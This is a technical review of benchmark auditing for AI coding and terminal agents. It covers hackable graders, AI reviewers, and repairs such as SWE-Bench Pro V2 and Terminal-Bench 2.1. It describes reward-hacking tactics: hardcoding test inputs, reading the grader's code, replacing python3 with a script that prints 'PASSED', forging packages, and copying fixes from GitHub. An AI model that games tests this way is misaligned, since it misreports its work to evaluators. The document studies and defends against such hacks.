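The opposite mistake is to treat every patch that differs from the gold patch as wrong. The issue behind django-11163 concerns an empty list. One attacking patch handles empty lists correctly but, unlike the gold patch, does not handle other empty collections. Rajan's 22.4% includes this task, though the patch arguably fixes the reported issue.

Two stricter counts address this problem. Counting only the tasks with a patch that a human reader considered a real hack gives 8 of 49 (16.3%). Counting only differences on inputs that the issue states gives 4 of 49 (8.2%).

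The 8.2% is probably too low. In astropy-7166, a tool should supply documentation for every property of a class, but one attacking patch does so only for a property named "bar", the name used in the test. The reader called this a real hack. The stricter count excludes it because the script found no difference on an input it had labelled as coming from the issue. The Sonnet 4 audit had only 25 passing patches, so in a review of similar size a person can check them all. No person read the 179 differing patches behind Sonnet 5.5's higher rates.

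### The terminal-task audit

Zeng and colleagues report a larger audit of 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. Three models tried to pass each task without doing it, and could not see the grader's code. Because the tasks involve work such as configuring a server, there is often no patch to compare with a gold patch, so an AI judge decided whether each passing run was a hack. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms.

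The audit found 409 hackable tasks, or 22%. Passing attacks need checking, because the judge classed a quarter of them as legitimate solutions even though the models were instructed to cheat. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was nearly half.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published the hacks as a dataset in *Terminal Wrench*. In 62% of them, the agent's work passed the tests but contained no real logic. For example, a script for monitoring disks ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk's health from its file name. In 15%, the agent read the grader's code or the answers.

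The 22% figure needs care because earlier papers on the same audit give lower ones. Bercovich and colleagues count 331 hackable tasks (18%). *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323 out of 1,968 (16%), a total that includes some tasks more than once. The largest change is in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 13 to 47 out of 89 between the June and October papers. All three papers report the same 3,632 successful hacks, so the increase probably comes from a change in how the researchers counted or confirmed tasks rather than from new attacks.

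### How often passing runs are wrong

A hackable task could accept wrong work, but real agents may rarely submit wrong work. Rajan looked for an effect on scores in 134 public SWE-bench submissions. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks of similar difficulty.

Most of this gap arises because hackable tasks are also easier to pass, since an attacker can hack a task only if it can get some patch through the tests. The hackable tasks from the first run showed no clear difference from random sets of equally passable tasks (p = 0.09). Combining three runs gave a modest difference (p = 0.014). Weak tests therefore probably raise scores somewhat, but this comparison is too indirect to estimate by how much.

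*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines real passing runs. For each run, an AI agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the run's patch may have missed, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the run's patch fails it. A second AI agent then judges, without relying on the gold patch, whether the instruction requires the tested behaviour. If the instruction does require it, TestJack counts the run as wrong.

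One task is to make a music server store each album's image files. An agent's patch collected the file names but never created the database column for storing them. The benchmark's only changed test for this task checks that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`, so the patch passed.

Of 4,487 passing runs, TestJack found 1,545 (34.4%) to be wrong. Without them, the overall success rate falls from 50.6% to 33.2%.

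| Benchmark | Passing runs | Found wrong | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplies 80% of the runs found wrong. Without it, the overall rate would be 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

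The 7.6% figure for SWE-bench Verified is much lower than the 19.78% that Yu, Cao and colleagues found with their strengthened tests. The two studies examined different agents, but the source of the tests may also contribute to the gap. Yu, Cao and colleagues based their tests' expected results on the gold patch, which can penalise choices that the issue leaves open, as with the numeric passwords in the Django task.

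### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

DeepSWE consists of original tasks with graders that its developers wrote by hand to accept any correct solution. TestJack found 43.5% of its passing runs wrong. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

The two audits found differences in behaviour at similar rates. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result from the gold patch on a requirement stated in the instruction. Two AI models then judged separately whether each was wrong, and agreed that 47 were. A stricter AI review confirmed that 12 of the 47 were wrong, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

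Most of the gap therefore comes from the different rules for confirming an error. TestJack counts a run as wrong if it fails one test of behaviour that a single AI reviewer marks as required. Rajan requires three AI verdicts that the patch itself is wrong, so a patch that departs slightly from the instruction can count as an error in TestJack but as harmless in Rajan's audit. TestJack also counts requirements that the instruction only implies, unless most of the models missed them.

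Rajan also used a later version of the benchmark and left out tasks whose tests already had fixes, which probably lowered the rate. But these differences cannot explain the drop from 542 patches to 12 within Rajan's own audit.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the true rate. Rajan's is a lower bound, because new tests for the eight affected tasks rejected 31 of the 437 patches that had previously passed, counting all the models on the leaderboard, and nobody had reviewed 19 of those 31.

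TestJack's figure depends heavily on the procedure. A cheaper version runs each accepted test on every other passing run of the same task, and it rejected 64.0% of DeepSWE's passing runs. The full audit rejected only about half of those. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear instructions, which they found in 29 of the 113 tasks. One such task introduces a setting that records whether a text window is "following the end" but never defines it for windows with automatic scrolling turned off. In all 30 passing runs, the agent interpreted the setting differently from the gold patch. Yao and colleagues treat this as a fault in the instruction and do not count it against the agents.

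The choice of rule greatly affects the benchmark's score. Applying TestJack's rate lowers DeepSWE's success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%, while removing 0.9% of the passes would leave it at 45.3%. Both audits relied on AI models for the final verdicts. Engineers could narrow the gap between the two rates by reading a random sample of the patches that behaved differently. A hundred would be enough to distinguish a rate near 1% from one near 40%. Until they do, an audit should report both the share of passing patches that differ on a stated requirement and the share that reviewers confirmed as wrong.

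### Changing correct outputs into wrong ones

Some graders check numbers, tables or maps instead of code. A reviewer can test such a grader without an attacking model by damaging the reference output in known ways and seeing whether the grader still accepts it. Software engineers call this mutation testing when they apply it to programs.

Rajan tested the graders for 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science on 780 damaged outputs with rescaled values, added noise, shuffled rows or missing numbers. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it passed a table in which every location had been replaced by a missing value.

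An AI attacker with up to an hour per task had failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of these five. According to Rajan, this is because attackers look for shortcuts, while damaged outputs reveal loose tolerances and parts of the answer that the grader never reads.

A tolerance can be so loose that an answer of all zeros passes. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) describes a KernelBench task that applies softmax to 393,216 numbers. The results add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025 each. The grader allows an error of 0.01, about four thousand times that average, so it accepts a program that returns only zeros.

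Testing errors just inside and outside the tolerance would not reveal this problem. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports such a test, in which the grader accepted every numerical error up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every one from 1.01 times upwards. This shows that the grader applies its tolerance correctly, but the softmax grader could pass the same test with a tolerance that is far too large.

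Choosing the right error limit may require an expert in the subject. One of Rajan's five loose graders accepts a map of magnetic susceptibility even when every value is multiplied by 1.34. Rajan repaired the other four but left this one because a specialist would have to decide how much error to allow.

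## Using AI models as reviewers

Having an engineer read a task alongside its tests and gold solution costs about $100. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model do this for about $0.60 per task. At those prices, reviewing the 34,285 tasks in their study costs about $20,000 with the model and $3.4 million with engineers. The value of the cheaper review depends on how many of its findings are right and how many flaws it misses.

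### From a checklist to an automated review

The Auto Benchmark Audit system starts with an agent that downloads the benchmark's code and data, then writes a script that records where each task's instruction, reference answer, tests and environment are. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7 with command-line access, opens those files and checks them against a written rubric. Each task gets a fresh session, so the findings on one task cannot influence the next.

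The rubric has three categories. An instruction issue means the agent lacks information it needs to pass. An environment issue means the files or software conflict with the task, such as when the agent has to use a program that isn't installed. An evaluation issue means the tests are too strict, too lenient or check something other than the task, or that the reference answer is wrong. For each finding, the auditor must cite files as evidence, explain the harm and suggest a fix.

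The auditor sets the severity by imagining that five competent developers receive only the instruction and estimating whether most would produce work that passes the tests.

- **0, none:** The instruction is sufficient and the tests are fair. A very hard task can still score 0.
- **1, minor:** A developer could work out what the tests want, but only with deliberate effort, such as searching the project's history.
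- **2, major:** No amount of expertise would supply the missing information, or the tests check the wrong things.

For example, a task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, requires the agent to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator that accepts keyboard input from other programs. The test looks for the emulator's control channel at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path that isn't in the instruction. The auditor rated this flaw as major, and the benchmark's maintainers independently fixed it.

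A major issue does not always make a task impossible. For example, one task in Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, asks for three researchers' names, but the grader checks only two. The major level's wording closely follows the worst rating in OpenAI's instructions for SWE-bench annotators, and that rating also combined several different faults.

In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts and the test output. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues compared the modes on eight benchmarks and found that static mode caught, on average, 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found. They consider this a substantial overlap, but a reviewer who reads only the files would miss almost half of those issues.

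The detailed rubric seems to matter less than the model. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) built a narrower AI reviewer that looks only for tests that reject correct fixes. When they replaced its long instructions with one paragraph, it caught 72% of known bad tasks, down from 81%, and wrongly flagged 6% of good tasks, up from 3%.

### Major issues in a quarter of the tasks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran the static audit on 168 benchmarks. It found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

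| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major | Minor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
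| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

These are shares of flagged tasks, not of confirmed flaws. A few benchmarks also strongly affect the totals. Five of the 22 safety benchmarks supply 59% of the tasks flagged as major in that field. In one of them, PrefCleanBench, the auditor flagged 115 of 116 tasks, so either those tasks share one flaw or the auditor misunderstood the benchmark. The researchers checked a sample of findings by hand, but the sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them in safety or medicine, the fields with the highest rates.

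The static audit may flag too few tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 21 tasks as major and 36 as minor, but OpenAI's engineers had found serious flaws in 82. Even if all 57 flagged tasks were among those 82, the audit missed at least 25.

### How often the flags are right

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues measured an AI reviewer's accuracy against three lists of known flaws, using the older Claude Opus 4.6. They reported recall, the share of known flaws that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are real. A finding is a strict match if it identifies the same root cause as the list. The figures in brackets also count partial matches, which identify the right area but not the exact problem.

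| Benchmark | Known issues | Recall | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7% (81.0%) | 24 | 58.3% (70.8%) |
| BixBench (bioinformatics) | 24 | 62.5% (79.2%) | 28 | 50.0% (71.4%) |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 12 | 83.3% (91.7%) | 27 | 40.7% (51.9%) |

The Terminal-Bench 2 list is good evidence because the maintainers compiled it without seeing the audit. They had proposed fixes to 22 tasks, 18 of which had flaws that could affect an agent. The auditor completely missed four issues, including one in the task fix-git, where leftover installation files let an agent cheat.

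Precision is probably higher than the table shows, because a finding that matches nothing on the list may still be real. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' proposal did not cover. The researchers reviewed the 11 findings on seven of these tasks and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

Recall figures for AI auditors are safer to use when they count only strict matches, where the auditor flags the actual flaw. According to Aggarwal and Hu, recall on Task Verification Bench, a test of AI auditors, can look up to 54 percentage points too high if any flag on a flawed task counts as a detection. For instance, an auditor might flag an instruction and get credit for finding a bug in the tests.

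### What a reviewer can expect from 100 flags

Of 100 flags at the Terminal-Bench 2 rates, 58 would identify a known flaw exactly, 13 would point to the right area, and 29 would match no known flaw. Those 58 would cover two-thirds of the known flaws, leaving about 29 without an exact match.

But those rates come from tasks that the maintainers already knew needed repair. In a whole benchmark, the reviewer also gets flags on sound tasks. If p is the share of tasks that are flawed, r the recall and f the share of sound tasks that the AI wrongly flags, then

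precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Aggarwal and Hu tested their reviewer on 206 tasks that they had not used to develop it. The reviewer flags a task only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both classify its tests as too strict. It caught 100 of 112 bad tasks (r = 89%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 good ones (f = 4%).

| Flawed tasks in the benchmark | Correct flags out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 91 |
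| 10% | 71 |
| 5% | 54 |

A team that repairs its tasks and repeats the audit with the same reviewer should therefore expect a larger share of the flags to be wrong. The true numbers are probably worse than these, because Aggarwal and Hu tested only clear cases. For example, the good tasks were ones that nearly every leading agent had solved.

### BenchGuard and the cost of using several models

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a model all of a task's files in one request. The model compares the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment, merges findings that a single fix would resolve, and states its confidence in each.

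This cross-checking works well on contradictions between files. One ScienceAgentBench instruction tells the agent to use `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another asks for molecules in SMILES, a chemical notation, while the grader checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". BenchGuard found 12 such issues in tasks that annotators and nine subject experts had already reviewed, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12.

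Those 12 issues show that BenchGuard can find real flaws, but they don't show how many it misses, because BenchGuard itself produced the list. Auto Benchmark Audit's recall on ScienceAgentBench has the same limitation, since it uses the same 12 issues.

BixBench provides a better test. Independent experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided their revisions into 24 issues. Five models together correctly pinpointed 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%). The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, pinpointed 13 (54.2%). Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

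The higher recall comes with many more findings to read. The five models produced 383, including duplicates. Of these, 111 at least partly matched an expert's revision, and another 24 pointed to strong inconsistencies, spread across five tasks, that the experts had not corrected. The other 248 were mostly general worries about the grading, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had. About 35% of the findings were therefore useful. Keeping only the issues that at least three models identified would shorten the list, but recall would fall to 11 of 24.

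Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort the 272 findings that matched no revision, or about 13 seconds per finding. That is enough time to dismiss a generic complaint but not to settle a difficult one, and they describe the five extra tasks only as possible inconsistencies. In one of these tasks, all five models noticed something the experts had missed, which is that the reference program drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. But every model missed an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio" that the experts had clarified.

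### AI agents and engineers on the same tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro that allows a more direct comparison. An automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task with access to its code and environment, so they could run tests and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinions from the instruction, tests and gold patch before seeing the AI analysis.

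| | AI agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 with low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's overall estimate of 30% lies between the two results. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of the broken tasks, which specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two.

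Engineers and agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete fixes. Engineers chose this as the main problem in about 69 tasks, and agents in about 30. Engineers were also more likely to give a task several labels. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories that the agents assigned. The Decoder reports this as agreement between the two sides, but the figure covers the type of flaw, not whether the task was broken.

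The comparison has two limits. A researcher made the final decisions in the AI review, so the 200 are not the agents' verdicts alone. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any task, which could mean that the filter was very accurate or that they expected to find a flaw. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped distinguish these explanations.

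It would also have shown how many flaws the filter missed. No person reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the 34.1% includes only flawed tasks that the filter flagged. If a tenth of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the total would rise to about 40%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides some evidence that the filter missed flaws. It describes a revision that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. At least 194 of those 480 must have been unflagged, though the revision may have corrected milder flaws than OpenAI was looking for.

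OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It withdrew the recommendation after this audit and named no replacement.

An independent auditor had warned against the switch in February, after using Claude to review 100 random tasks. The auditor emphasised lenient tests more than OpenAI did. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The auditor also criticised the lists of requirements that SWE-Bench Pro adds to its instructions, because many of those details go untested. The random sample may partly explain the difference, because OpenAI's filter relied partly on failed attempts, which seldom reveal a lenient test.

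### Five AI audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Other teams have also used AI models to audit the same 731 tasks.

| Audit | What the AI read | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit (static) | All task files | 85 major, 142 minor (31%) |
| OpenAI's agents | Files, code and model attempts | 200 (27%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Files, then failed attempts | 200 (27%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Instruction and tests only | 258 (35%) |
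| SWEPatchTest | Issue, gold patch and tests | 270 (37%) |

The last row comes from *SWEPatchTest* (2026), in which an AI model scored each task from 0 to 100 and the researchers set aside those below 80.

The totals are close, but the audits looked for different problems. Aggarwal and Hu searched only for tests that are too strict, yet they flagged more tasks than OpenAI's agents found broken for any reason. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, reading the files flagged 161 tasks and reading failed attempts flagged 54, but the two steps had only 15 tasks in common. A single AI audit is therefore weak evidence that the tasks it didn't flag are sound.

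AI reviewers can assess a task without seeing the gold patch. This may be an advantage over the SWE-bench annotators, who probably overlooked hidden requirements because they had already seen it. Aggarwal and Hu normally hide the gold patch from their AI reviewer. When they showed it, 5 of 138 verdicts changed, about as many as when they reran the same review.

### Which checks to delegate

AI reviewers more often misjudge whether something is a flaw, or how serious it is, than get the facts wrong. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates graders, audits existing ones, and tries to refute each finding. Of 565 rejected findings, 83% mistook an intended design choice for a flaw or overstated the severity, while 4% involved invented numbers or misread code. People checking AI flags should therefore spend most of their time on whether the problem would change a result.

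Running a patch against the grader can settle part of that question. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks, this way. Two AI models flagged test conditions that might reject correct work. An agent then wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected that fix. *Veritas* applies the same rule to lenient graders. In DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the gold patch with one piece removed, although in some of them the missing piece may not have mattered.

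When a test rejects an alternative fix, someone still has to decide whether the fix was reasonable. In the SWE-Gym audit, AI models made that decision. To check their verdicts, two of the researchers judged 45 flagged conditions without knowing what the models had decided. For 33 of them, both agreed that the instruction and code left the detail open. They also judged 30 unflagged conditions, of which one researcher considered three open and the other considered only one open. Zhang and colleagues then rechecked 79 random tasks that the audit had cleared and found errors in two. OpenAI's audit had no comparable check on its unflagged tasks.

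| Check | Who or what should settle it |
|---|---|
| Do the instruction, gold solution and grader name the same files and formats? | An AI reviewer, with a person confirming the cited lines |
| Does a test require something that the instruction never states? | An AI reviewer to flag it, then a correct alternative solution run against the test |
| Does the grader accept incomplete or false work? | A wrong solution run against the grader |
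| Does the environment work? | The gold solution run in it, with logs from real attempts |
| Is a disputed requirement or scientific choice reasonable? | A person who knows the subject |
| What did the AI reviewer miss? | People reading a random sample of unflagged tasks |

For the last check, a modest sample is enough to rule out a high flaw rate. If people read 60 random unflagged tasks and find no flaws, probably fewer than 5% of all unflagged tasks are flawed. At about $100 per task, this review costs about $6,000, compared with $200 to $400 for the AI audit of a 500-task benchmark.

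## Repairing flawed tasks and checking the repairs

After a review, the developers can drop a flagged task, rewrite its instruction, change its tests, repair its environment, or isolate the grader so that the agent can't interfere with it. The choice affects how hard the task is and how to compare new scores with old ones.

| Repair | Effect on difficulty | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
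| Drop the task | None for the other tasks, but the mix may change | Recalculate from the per-task results |
| Rewrite the instruction | Usually easier, because the agent learns more | Run the agents again |
| Loosen the tests | As hard as the task's author intended | Regrade saved work |
| Tighten the tests | Harder to pass with incomplete work | Regrade saved work |
| Repair the environment | Easier if missing software or tight limits caused failures | Run the agents again |
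| Isolate the grader | None for honest work | Regrade saved work |
| Cut network access | Harder for agents that were looking up the answer | Run the agents again |

Regrading works only if the developers kept each agent's patch or output files. It doesn't help if the instruction has changed, because an agent given the new instruction might have built something else.

### Changing the instruction or the tests

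Maintainers disagree about whether to edit the instruction or the tests when the two conflict. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) usually edit the tests, because stating in the instruction what the grader expects gives the agent part of the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* edited instructions and left the hidden tests alone, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures.

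Whether to add a missing detail to the instruction or discard the task depends on the detail. One SWE-bench Pro task requires a scan of the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the test requires the name of its folder without the extension, such as "Sample" instead of "Sample.app". The original instruction omitted this rule, and every agent failed. Adding it revealed very little of the solution, and all five systems in the comparison then solved the task. But if a test depends on how the gold patch is written, stating the requirement would reveal the solution, so the engineers discarded such tasks.

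Their rule also left them almost no way to repair lenient tests. They discarded 33 tasks because the tests checked too little and repaired only one by adding a check.

### SWE-bench Pro V2

The revision reduced SWE-bench Pro from 731 tasks to 642. AI audits flagged 200 tasks in the last main round, and 23 contracted engineers checked every flag. They spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task. For each claim in the audits, they recorded whether it was true and cited the relevant file and line. The revision removed 89 of the 200 tasks, repaired 68 and left 43 unchanged.

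A final review then led to edits in many tasks that the audits had not flagged, bringing the total to 391 repaired and 89 discarded. Not all of these 480 tasks were broken. In 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. Another 15 repairs reworded an instruction without fixing any flaw.

To validate a new instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch wrote a solution from the text alone. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check avoids the hindsight that probably misled the SWE-bench Verified annotators. According to the paper's abstract, every revised instruction passed the check, but the account of the final review, in which 116 more instructions were edited, doesn't mention it.

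The revision also isolated the grader. The original software graded each patch in the container where the agent had worked, so an agent could replace the `python3` program with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full marks. The new software applies the patch to a fresh copy of the environment. This caught agents that had forged a software package they couldn't download. A forgery inside the patch would carry over to the fresh copy, so the maintainers also search patches for signs of forgery.

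During a run, an agent can now connect only to its model's server. In an earlier round, one model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once GitHub was blocked.

Eleven systems score between 87.2% and 99.4% on the revised benchmark. The best published score was 80.3% when OpenAI audited the original, but the task list and network rules have changed since then, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the repairs. Results on individual tasks are better evidence. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier configuration had failed the same 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. A separate fix to the grader changed 44 runs from fail to pass. Those runs had failed because the agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change.

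These repairs mostly address false fails. A blind solution shows that correct work can pass, but doesn't test whether wrong work fails. Rajan's later attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One passing patch replaced a general tool for rewriting search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another implemented a security option that rejects only the two arguments used in the tests. Rajan didn't attack the original versions, so it is unclear whether the revision made the tasks harder to hack.

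### The separate SWE-Bench Pro Verified

Another team independently repaired the same benchmark and called the result SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, this team refined 102 tasks based on public issue reports and outside audits, hid leftover test files, and blocked a list of code-hosting sites. It checked its repairs by having models attempt the tasks.

Attempts by models cost less than attempts by engineers and can produce more varied solutions. But a model that has memorized the original fix could pass even if the new instruction is still incomplete, so a blind human solution is stronger evidence that the instruction is complete. Blocking a list of sites is weaker than blocking all of them, since an agent may find a site that isn't on the list.

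With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 of its failures became passes. Access to answers had raised that model's score far more than unfair tasks had lowered it.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI review and trial attacks before its release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. In 16 tasks, the instruction and tests did not match. Twelve had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page, and eight had problems with their environment or resource limits. Some tasks had more than one flaw.

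One AI agent gathers issue reports and logs of past runs, a second labels the flaw and proposes a repair, and a third runs the gold solution and challenges the proposal. The agents can't change the benchmark themselves, and a maintainer reviews every proposal. This review matters because the final release repaired only 20 of the 35 tasks the workflow flagged, and the workflow missed eight others that the release repaired. These counts follow from the workflow's precision of 57.1% and recall of 71.4%.

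Resource limits must allow the gold solution and the tests to run reliably, with at least 1.5 times the time, memory or processors they need. If a repair makes a task easier or harder, the maintainers record the change and don't adjust the task to restore its old pass rate.

The table shows how pass rates changed on some of the repaired tasks, averaged over the agents tested.

| Task | What changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
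|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instruction, tests, environment, limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instruction, memory | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| adaptive-rejection-sampler | Instruction, gold solution | 31.7% | 58.3% |
| query-optimize | Instruction, time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Gold solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Five tasks account for 63% of the total change. Buchanan and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to repaired graders, but one of the five is torch-tensor-parallelism, whose tests they did not change. The lower score on overfull-hbox is more accurate, because a broken setup had left the old tests without the right answer and they had accepted wrong outputs.

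Across all 89 tasks, the repairs raised the average score by about four percentage points. The abstract's figure of "over 10 percentage points" describes only the largest gains. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, probably because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them anyway. The ranking of the 19 agents stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958, though some moved by up to three places.

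Some of the new passes may be false. Rajan found four false passes on two Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, and version 2.1 did not fix the tests for either task. One is adaptive-rejection-sampler, where the agent writes a program that draws random numbers from a given distribution. The tests cover only a standard bell curve, so they accepted a program that gives wrong results for skewed distributions. Version 2.1 made this task's instruction clearer but kept the same tests, and the pass rate nearly doubled.

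The AI developer Z.ai had earlier released its own repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. However, Z.ai adapted the tasks to one agent program, Claude Code, and five tasks include a statement that the agent can't read images, which could handicap an agent that can.

### Checking a new test by running it

The usual repair for a lenient grader is to add a test. The minimum check is to run it on the gold patch, which must pass, and on the wrong patch that exposed the flaw, which must fail.

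Rajan's results show why having a model read the test isn't enough. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote repair tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The causes included wrong import paths and checks that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

An AI judge then assessed whether tests would block particular wrong patches. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and only 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 rejected the gold patch and 16 accepted both the gold patch and the wrong one. Discarding tests that fail on the gold patch removes only the first kind of error. In the runs with that filter, 26 of 42 verdicts were right.

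A task counts as repaired only if its new tests block every known wrong patch, so an error on one test can make the result for the whole task wrong. Without the filter, the judge reported seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but the test runs confirmed only one. Eight tasks is a small sample and Sonnet 4 is an old model, so these rates may not apply to current models. In later work on a training dataset, Rajan obtained tests that passed both checks for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

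The checking software can fail too. Rajan's repair runs read patches from a file that another run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches they targeted were not the confirmed ones. A second script applied whichever parts of a patch fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message. A checking script should stop if a patch doesn't apply in full and store each patch with a fixed identifier.

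Even a test that passes both checks can be unfair, as the numeric-password test for the Django task may be. A repair therefore needs a third check to confirm that other correct solutions still pass.

### Attack-and-repair loops

A single repair often fixes one weakness and leaves others. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent patch the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken. Almost all the original attacks stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

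On the four benchmarks that improved (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These four already had better isolation between agent and grader, so the result may not carry over to other benchmarks. The rates also don't measure whether the patched graders still accept honest work.

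The main risk of hardening a grader carelessly is that it will reject honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues built a loop in which one model attacks the grader, a second repairs it, and a solver checks that a legitimate solution still passes. On KernelBench, they used the gold solution as the solver to save money. The success rate of published attacks fell from 62% to zero, but the final grader also rejected every honest submission. The repairs had blocked the standard way of loading custom graphics code, which the instructions recommend but the gold solution never uses. The researchers had to relax the grader afterwards. On Terminal-Bench, where a model acted as the solver, the pass rate for honest attempts still fell by 11 percentage points after the repairs.

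Zeng and colleagues improved on this design. They first isolate the grader by copying only the expected output files to a separate sandbox. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then runs up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. It can read the grader's code, which helps it find weaknesses that a stronger attacker might find without seeing the code. Each repair must pass a review, accept a set of known honest solutions, and allow a fresh solver to finish the task.

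The table shows the share of attempts by the stronger Claude Opus 5 that passed on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| State of the graders | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks using published methods | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
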